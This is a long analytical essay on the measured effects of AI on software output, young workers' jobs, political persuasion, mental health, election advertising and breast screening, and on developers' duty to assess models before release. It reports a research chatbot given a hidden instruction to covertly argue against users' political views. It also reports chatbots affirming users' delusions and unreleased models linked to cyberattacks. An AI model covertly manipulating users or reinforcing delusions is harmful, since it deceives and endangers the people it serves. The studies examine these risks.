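AI's effect on output should appear first in software, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-users in the same year were probably using AI privately. To check whether people adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, they ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI.

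The coding tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that complete tasks on their own. With all three, developers made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases (versions packaged for people to use). Lines of code rose about seventeenfold, but line count is a poor measure of output.

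Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and launch it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what comes out of one stage and the human effort at the next, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A simplified version of their model shows how strict a limit this is. Let output at one stage be

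Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code coming in and H is human effort, both starting at 1. (The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are only for illustration.) Doubling X raises Y by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by just 26%, unless people also worked more or AI took over their part of the job. Newer agents do take over some of that part, so the limit may loosen.

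More releases do not necessarily benefit the public, so the team examined both the number of new apps and their use in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the four, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, but the data cannot show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

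The gains are also uneven. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers in which the less experienced used AI most, but the productivity gains went to the experienced. The data end in 2024, before the newer agents, but they give reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of large benefit.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

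Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most discussed evidence on employment in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which uses monthly records from ADP, a payroll company for American employers. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of the extent to which a language model could do the tasks in each job. Because these ratings measure capability rather than use, they repeated the analysis with data on what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do, and found much the same pattern.

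Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the other groups. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

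An often-quoted figure of 16% comes from an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). It isn't comparable with the simpler measure because it is a regression estimate that allows for shocks to whole firms, such as a bad year at one employer. The simpler measure rose from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. The firm-level estimates still show a decline, but they vary in precision and have been sensitive to how the team processes the data.

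The gap between exposed and unexposed jobs opened because firms hired fewer beginners. Employers do not seem to be dismissing young people more often, as departures fell in both groups. Base pay hardly changed. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, and does not appear in the same way where they mostly use it as a helper. One possible reason is that a model can replace a new graduate's textbook knowledge more easily than the judgement someone has picked up over fifteen years in the job.

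### Rival explanations

Interest rates rose in 2022, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work made it harder to train beginners. Any of these could have hurt young office workers around the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of them by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then adjusting for other occupational characteristics. The table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms present since 2018.

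| Adjustment | Relative change in employment, percentage points | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | Yes |
| Working from home | −15.2 | Yes |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | Barely |
| All three together | −8.0 | No |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, although the measure of sensitivity to them dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also changes little. Education is the serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the estimate and the data do not show whether the smaller figure is more accurate. If graduates are doing worse for another reason, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But if AI is especially good at graduates' work, the adjustment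 removes part of the effect the team wants to measure.

Exposed occupations had also followed a different path from other occupations before ChatGPT, doing unusually well early in the pandemic and then losing ground. About 13 points of their 30-point relative decline since mid-2020 reversed that early gain. The other 17 points took them below their position in 2018 and 2019, and the decline continued for more than three years after a return to normal should have ended.

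It is also unclear how far the figures apply to the whole country. Over 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The true gap in the survey could easily be zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, but differ on education, health and public administration. Some young people may have found jobs with employers outside ADP's sample, which contains few very small firms. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey probably also explain part of the difference.

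Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. That effect is hard to measure by comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not, because adopters differ from other firms in many ways, and a firm without AI may still lose business to a competitor that has it.

### Studies that find little effect

The Budget Lab at Yale University studied the whole labour market. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in the jobs at greatest risk should shrink (Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*). The researchers used a dissimilarity index, which adds up the size of the change in every occupation's share of employment and halves the total. If clerks went from 10% of workers to 8%, nurses from 5% to 7%, and nothing else changed, the index would be 2%. In October 2025 they reported that the mix of occupations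 was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the acceleration had begun before AI was widely used (Datamation, *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*). In their update of 14 October 2026, they still found no connection between measures of AI use and employment or unemployment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026).

This contradicts the Stanford study less than the headlines suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no economy-wide job loss. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them began in the more exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall among those in exposed jobs therefore comes to roughly 1% of all employment, too little to move an index of occupations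 much. If a firm keeps its older accountants and stops hiring new ones, accountancy's share of the workforce will decline only slowly.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, pose a harder challenge to the claim that AI has large effects, because they studied the group it would be expected to hurt. They used the government's monthly household survey to follow graduates aged 22 to 25 through August 2026, and compared them with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Unemployment among the recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group. Counting those who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one made their unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still showed no significant relative increase. The survey reaches few recent graduates each month, so a modest effect could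 go undetected.

A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but now waits tables also counts as employed. This may be why *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports a bleaker result. Among new graduates from the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

The press has also reported much larger numbers. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, cited an estimate from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend implies. This is weaker evidence than the payroll study because it has no comparison group and extends the earlier trend through a pandemic. White-collar employment also began to fall in April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT's launch, when few employers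 could have reorganised around it. The researchers themselves mention interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as possible causes.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies, calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems right about the size of the effect, but perhaps too skeptical that there is one. The gap among young workers has kept widening, it is largest where people use AI to replace tasks, and SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, says other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in Britain. AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some office jobs, though the reduction could be anywhere from slight to substantial.

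### How AI does on each test in the economy

There is strong evidence that many people use AI. Besides the account counts, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which close to half of American workers said they had used it. It is still uncertain how much of this use is more than occasional.

Hardly any direct evidence shows how much people depend on AI. The best evidence would come from a sudden withdrawal of AI, or from asking people how much money they would want to give it up for a month. The software results allow a rough guess. If taking the tools away only undid the gain, releases would fall from 130 to 100, or by 23%. They could fall further if programmers had lost skills or firms had stopped training beginners. Furman's simulation concerns the economy's dependence on the AI boom. If construction stopped and the gains in AI shares vanished, growth would be about half a percentage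 point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, even if AI tools remained available.

There is good evidence that AI makes programmers produce more and weak evidence that it has raised productivity across the economy, while researchers disagree about its effect on young people's jobs. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, which fits the pattern in software. None of these studies isolates the effect of releasing a single model, which a developer would need to know. Assessing effects on beliefs, health and elections requires other kinds of evidence.

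AI meets the test of affecting people who don't use it, though so far mostly through data centres. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had raised the price of memory chips, and that software prices had also risen, perhaps partly because of added AI features. Together these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation. Anyone who buys a laptop pays more, whether or not they use AI. In Furman's model, the AI boom also raises interest rates, which holds back house building. If the payroll study is right that AI is the cause, young applicants who never get an interview would be a more serious case.

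Persistence is the hardest to judge after only four years. The gap in young people's employment has outlasted the rise in interest rates, and the effects on coding have grown with each generation of tools. Chip prices may fall back when manufacturers add capacity, and construction boosts GDP only while it continues. It will take years of earnings records to establish whether the people who missed a first job in 2024 or 2025 catch up.

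## What has AI measurably done to beliefs, health and public life?

Job losses usually show up in payroll records, but nobody keeps similar records of what people believe or how lonely they feel. Researchers therefore mostly have to run experiments, and the results can depend on how closely the experiment resembles ordinary life, which has made a tenfold difference to results in research on political persuasion.

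### Persuasion in arranged conversations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

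| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

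AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very poor at noticing when a partner's claims were false, so a dishonest persuader would apparently lose little persuasiveness.

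In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI model gave 21 pence more on average than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

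### Persuasion in ordinary use

These results make it natural to worry that a company could quietly instruct its chatbot to change its users' politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this directly. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided the participants at random into three groups:

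- One group kept the ordinary chatbot for eight more weeks.
- Another group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
- The remaining group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

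The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. The team also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a vote. The covert arguments shifted that vote by 1 percentage point (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

The 21 points cannot be compared directly with the 13 in the British experiments, because the 21 is a change in the share of people who would vote a certain way and the 13 is an average movement along a scale. On the American team's five-point opinion scale, the open conversation shifted opinions by 0.49, or about 12 points if the scale ran from 0 to 100. So the two teams closely agree on how much a persuasive conversation changes opinions when it takes place.

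Such conversations rarely happen in ordinary use. The researchers picked basic income because it touches on work, money and AI, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had come across any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never came across the subject.

The rarity of the covert arguments explains only part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who received at least one covert argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share (0.034 ÷ 0.51) gives roughly 0.07 for each person reached, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, against 212 in the open one, which fits the British finding about volume. Timing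 probably matters too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people had seen the covert arguments days or weeks earlier.

Hidden instructions can change users' opinions. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to be either favourable or balanced. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A covert slant therefore seems more dangerous on subjects that users raise themselves. Users do not often raise elections. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's model Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

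A company that tried this would also risk annoying its customers, because people with the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train a model to persuade. Neither team tested a campaign in which the AI starts the conversation, for instance by texting voters. If voters replied, that would get around the shortage of chances to persuade them.

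The British experiments measured real changes in people's answers, but for an assessment before release they come close to a capability evaluation. A developer could run one on a new model in a few weeks. The American experiment shows that such a test can be badly misleading as a forecast of what the public will come to believe.

### Distress among ChatGPT's users

On mental health, the most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week:

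- about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania
- about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent
- about 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

For every 100 million weekly users, these rates come to 70,000, 150,000 and 150,000 people. The groups overlap, so adding the numbers would count some people more than once. A weekly rate also understates how many people are affected over a year, unless the same people show the signs every week.

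To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used a detection system to find matching conversations in ChatGPT's traffic. Such conversations are so rare that false alarms can outnumber real cases, as with the detectors of machine-written text. If 70 users in 100,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, a system that finds them all but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag about 170 users, about 100 of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives and that its estimates might change materially, but it gave no margins of error. The system may also miss people who hide their condition, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

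Even accurate rates would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition, just as the large share of suicidal callers to a suicide helpline does not show that the helpline made them suicidal. Some of ChatGPT's users would have become ill anyway, and some may turn to it because they are already in distress and have no one else to talk to. ChatGPT may make some users worse and help others. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know what would have happened to similar people without the chatbot.

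OpenAI also reported that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 had cut the share of replies falling short of the company's standards by 65% to 80% in these kinds of conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on deliberately difficult test cases, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% for mental health and from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance, but the tests did not measure users' health. Neither test existed when OpenAI launched the earlier version in August, so the company learned of that version's low scores only after release.

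### Deaths, lawsuits and case reports

Several families have sued chatbot companies. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites an Associated Press report from November 2025 on seven lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and delusions. Character.AI, an AI companion service, faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users and announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported that month.

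A lawsuit can reveal much about a single death, including what the chatbot wrote and what the company knew. But it cannot show how often such deaths happen, or whether they are more common among chatbot users than among similar young people who don't use them. The bankruptcy is even weaker evidence of cause, since companies fail for many reasons.

Doctors' case reports have similar limits. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors thought the chatbot was one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, treatment and deterioration, but not the primary cause of the illness. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such reports can suggest mechanisms, such as a chatbot agreeing with a delusion and elaborating on it, but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. This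 mechanism is plausible enough that developers should take precautions against a chatbot confirming, for example, a frightened user's belief that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, even without knowing how many people chatbots have harmed.

Following users over time gives better evidence than collecting cases, but still leaves doubts. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and approached them again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. However, only 439 people answered the second survey, and the researchers' statistical correction for those who dropped out cannot fully replace the missing answers. Failing friendships may also lead a person both to turn to a companion chatbot and to become unhappier.

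### Experiments on loneliness

Random assignment avoids that problem. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one half of the group and for one day in the other. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the shorter one. People in the two-week group also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

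The effect is small, but it arose among people who mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. If the effect is real, an ordinary homework or office assistant can cause social harm that tests of companion products would miss. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the break ended, though by then only 442 people were responding. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being. Participants knew which group they were in, and may have made an effort to see friends because they were in a study about giving up AI.

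The experiment also provides some evidence about dependence on AI. Two weeks without it made no significant difference to how long people worked, though they may have got less done. The study accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded those who depended on it most.

Trials of other products have had mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for three weeks or played word games, with no overall difference in loneliness. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), an app designed to support well-being reduced loneliness and increased positive feelings over a semester, but did not reduce negative ones. AI may therefore have no single effect on loneliness. The result depends on the product, who uses it, and what they would otherwise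 be doing, so a developer cannot safely assume that a reassuring result from someone else's app applies to its own.

All of these trials were also too small to provide much evidence about rare disasters. If a chatbot triggered psychosis in one user in 10,000, a trial of 625 people would probably include no cases, but the same chatbot would cause 10,000 among 100 million users.

### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

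The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on advertisements made with AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. It published running totals through 2026, the first two in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) reported the third in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

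| Count in 2026 | Advertisements found | Spending to show them | Without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 52% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| To 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | Over 70% |

After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put final spending at $187 million, citing the journalism institute Poynter, and reported that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

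These sums are the cost of showing the advertisements, and the AI itself probably accounted for very little of it. The advertisements also used AI in very different ways, from replacing stock footage of something like a handshake to fabricating an opponent's speech. An advertisement for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that he never gave.

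The Wesleyan Media Project believes its totals are undercounts. It found the advertisements through news reports, its own staff's viewing and searches for AI disclaimers. This method probably makes disclosure look more common than it was, because advertisements with neither a label nor an obvious flaw are easier to miss. No federal law required labels, although more than thirty states had passed laws on AI-made media in political advertising by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*.

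None of this shows how many votes the advertisements changed. Campaigns spend most where races are close, so comparing results in places with more and fewer AI advertisements would be misleading. A better test would be to show randomly chosen voters either an AI-made advertisement or a conventional one with the same message, and compare how they voted. Velez and colleagues cite research finding that ordinary political advertisements have small effects on how voters see candidates. Using AI to replace a stock photograph should make little difference to those effects. A convincing fabrication could have a larger effect, because it gives voters false evidence about what a candidate said.

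Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg he worries that candidates may spend their time denying things they never said and that voters may decide to believe nothing at all. Vote counts would not capture either effect. These are an expert's fears rather than findings, but researchers could test the second by surveying the same voters before and after they see such advertisements.

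### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows what it takes to measure a consequence of AI properly. In Europe, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports outcomes for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to either this standard procedure or screening with AI. The AI system highlighted suspicious areas and sorted the images by risk, so that one radiologist examined the low-risk images and two examined the high-risk ones.

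The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These are often more aggressive, and some were missed at the last screening. There were 1.55 per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 per thousand screened without it. News reports, including ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), described this as a 12% reduction. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

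This still counted as a success because the data ruled out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. They wanted to know whether AI could reduce radiologists' work without making screening worse. An earlier analysis had found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Screening also caught a larger share of cancers with AI, 80.5% against 73.8%, with no more false alarms. It found 76 more cancers with AI (338 against 262), but only 11 fewer turned up later as interval cancers (82 against 93). Many of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The share caught improved for invasive cancers but not for the earliest, non-invasive kind, which is some evidence against this last possibility. The trial has not shown that fewer women die with AI screening.

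The study covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists, so hospitals elsewhere cannot assume the same result. But unlike OpenAI's estimates of distress, it had a comparison group, an outcome that matters to patients, and a limit on acceptable harm that the researchers fixed before they saw the data. It took almost five years from the first patient to the full results. Chatbot developers now replace their models several times in such a period, and a chatbot has thousands of uses rather than one.

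### Demonstrated, plausible and unmeasured effects

Randomised studies have shown a few effects of AI outside the economy. AI models can change people's stated opinions in conversations meant to persuade them, though most of the change fades within months. They can also persuade people to make small donations on the spot. AI can help radiologists find more cancers with less work. One experiment found that people were slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI. This finding is less certain because the effect was small and comes from a single study, but it is the best evidence so far that everyday use of a general-purpose chatbot affects people's social lives.

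It is plausible that chatbots worsen some users' delusions or suicidal thoughts, because doctors have described how this could happen and many users are vulnerable. The effect could range from a handful of tragedies to a public health problem. It is also plausible that fabricated advertisements mislead some voters, and that a covert slant on subjects people often ask about would shift opinion more than the American experiment did.

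Other effects have not been measured well. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether AI persuasion changes votes, and whether it replaces more honest or less honest persuasion by people. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) raises the possibility that people who talk less to one another gradually become worse at it without feeling lonely. A survey about loneliness would miss this decline. It could also take years to appear, and by then there may be few people who have never used a chatbot to serve as a comparison group.

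## Why should a larger social impact change what is expected before release?

By late 2026 there was much better evidence of how many people use AI than of what it does to them. Anyone who wants developers to do more before release therefore cannot lean on proven damage, because for most kinds of damage nobody has the proof. The usual moral argument starts from reach instead:

1. A widely released system affects people who never agreed to it.
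2. Some of these effects are hard to reverse.
3. Before release, the developer knows more about the system than anyone else does and can change it at the lowest cost.
4. The developer therefore has a duty to look for harmful effects before release, and the duty grows with the number of people the system will reach.

This argument supports assessing a system's social impact before release. It gives weaker support to requiring the developer to postpone the release or get someone's permission for it.

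### Effects without consent

AI affects people who never chose it. Laptop buyers pay more for memory because data centres need the same chips, and job applicants cannot opt out of the software that ranks their CVs. But a supermarket that opens next to a grocer also harms the grocer without consent, and few people think it should have asked permission. People accept a lot of harm from ordinary competition, partly because customers gain what the grocer loses. Lack of consent seems a more serious complaint when nobody gains in that way, or when the people harmed cannot object or go elsewhere. It therefore seems to matter more for a fabricated speech by a candidate than for higher memory prices, which resemble the grocer's loss.

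Users who accept a chatbot's terms have perhaps not agreed to very much, because they cannot knowingly accept a flaw that the developer has not found.

A better reason for the duty is that companies often do not pay for the harm they cause. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, lists industries whose firms once competed by neglecting safety, including garment making, meatpacking, steamboats and mining. Other people suffered the harm, and customers could not judge how safe a product was. This competition ended when regulation made the firms pay for the harm.

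The market sometimes punishes carelessness. Cruise, a self-driving car company, put its cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind. A crash is easy to trace to the car. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still argue over whether the product caused the harm, and where competition has done little to make companies careful. Most societal consequences of a chatbot are closer to the social media case, since nobody can trace one graduate's failure to get a job interview to one model. A developer has little commercial reason to look for effects that nobody will attribute to it.

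### What can be undone

Reversibility varies more than the argument suggests. A company can switch off a hosted chatbot in an afternoon, and the changes of opinion that AI persuaders produced in British experiments had mostly faded within a year. But nobody can recall published weights. Many effects fall in between. Schools that have rewritten their coursework around a chatbot could change it back, though that would take work, and it is too early to say whether people who missed a first job in 2025 will catch up.

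Assessors need to consider how long a harm would last as well as whether the product can be withdrawn. Withdrawing a chatbot does not repair the harm it has already done, and what Collingridge called entrenchment may make it hard to withdraw. An assessor who knows that a possible harm would fade within weeks can reasonably spend less time on it than on a less likely one that would last for decades.

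### What the developer knows

Before release, only the developer can test the model freely, inspect its training data and change either. Developers don't always use this opportunity. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved bizarrely in long conversations because, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, its developers evidently hadn't expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. Google apparently never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures, which it then got embarrassingly wrong. A few hours of testing would probably have exposed both faults before release, when they were easiest to fix.

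Other faults are much harder for the developer to see. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly "predicting" diagnoses that doctors had already made. Unlike a sepsis tool, which has one job, a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can list, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that its developer could not possibly take responsibility for the risks in every setting. A request for a persuasive email, for example, may look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster.

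So the premise supports a shared duty for the developer to examine the model and the uses it can foresee, and for a hospital, school or city government to examine its own setting. New York City's chatbot told businesses to break the law, and the city was better placed than any model developer to check the answers against its own rules.

An assessment due by release can also come too late. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes AI companies' experiments with unreleased models in the summer of 2026 that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. An assessment finished just before launch would not have protected the victims, who were also outsiders who had not agreed to take part. If a model can act on other people's computers, the duty to assess its consequences has to begin before the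 first risky test.

### An illustrative calculation

The argument says that the duty grows with reach, but not how much looking is worth paying for. A simple model helps here. Suppose that a developer is deciding whether to assess a chatbot before launch. The net value of the assessment to society is

N(pdh − tb) − F

where

- N is the number of users
- p is the chance that the chatbot has a serious flaw
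- d is the chance that the assessors find the flaw and the developer fixes it
- h is the loss per user if they do not
- t is the delay in weeks
- b is the benefit that each user gets from the chatbot per week
- F is the fixed cost of the assessment.

All the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose p is 0.05, d is 0.5 and h is $10. The assessment then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 = $0.25 per user. If it delays the launch by one week and b is $0.10, the net gain is $0.15 per user. If F is $5 million, the assessment pays for itself above about 33 million users, and at a billion users its net benefit is $145 million.

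If the assessment takes three weeks, the delay costs each user $0.30, more than the $0.25 saved, so the assessment costs more than it saves at any scale. The net loss grows with the number of users, reaching $55 million at a billion users.

Having more users increases the harm avoided and the benefit postponed in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is larger. It does spread the fixed cost of an assessment. A $5 million assessment costs $50 per user for 100,000 users and half a cent per user for a billion. Large reach is therefore a good reason to pay for an assessment, though it does little to justify delaying release. With these numbers, the longest delay that could be worthwhile is two and a half weeks, whether the chatbot has a million users or a billion. A longer delay needs a further reason, and there are at least two candidates, which the last rows of the table add to the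 model.

| Case | Net gain per user, before fixed cost | Users needed to cover $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| One week's delay | $0.15 | 33 million |
| Three weeks' delay | −$0.05 | No number is enough |
| No delay, because assessors work while the developer finishes the product | $0.25 | 20 million |
| Three weeks' delay; the flaw also costs non-users $5 for every user | $0.075 | 67 million |
| Three weeks' delay; nobody can repair the flaw after release, so the loss per user is $30 | $0.45 | 11 million |

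Assessors usually find more when they have more time, so d should rise with t. An extra week costs $0.10 per user, and the flaw has an expected cost of $0.50 (0.05 × $10), so the week is worth it only if it raises the chance of finding and fixing the flaw by at least 20 percentage points. If the flaw is irreparable and costs $30, seven points are enough. In most assessments, assessors probably find the obvious faults early and then make slower progress, which is a reason to start assessments sooner rather than run them longer.

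I would hesitate to use such a model to decide a real launch.

The calculation uses averages, but a flaw in a single model affects all its users at once. At a billion users, the example has a 5% chance of losing $10 billion, and a society may sensibly pay more than the average loss to avoid that. The loss per person may also grow with reach. A pupil with a false idea about history can ask a classmate, but that doesn't help if the whole class got the idea from the same chatbot. In such cases, reach justifies some delay. The benefit b, however, should be the improvement over whatever people can use in the meantime. A new version of an existing chatbot may add very little in three weeks, in which case people lose little by waiting.

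The sum is also for society as a whole, not for the company. A developer loses revenue if it delays, but may bear only a little of the $10 if it launches with a flaw. Skipping an assessment can therefore be rational for the company even when everyone else would want it done.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's main argument against demands for more work before release is that release itself provides the most useful evidence. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI posted in early 2025, contrasts two views of progress. In the first, AI jumps suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, so developers have to practise by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities warrant. OpenAI says it treated GPT-2 this way. In the second, which OpenAI now holds, AI improves step by step, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI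 calls the resulting policy iterative deployment, and also expects frequent releases to give society time to adapt and let people benefit sooner.

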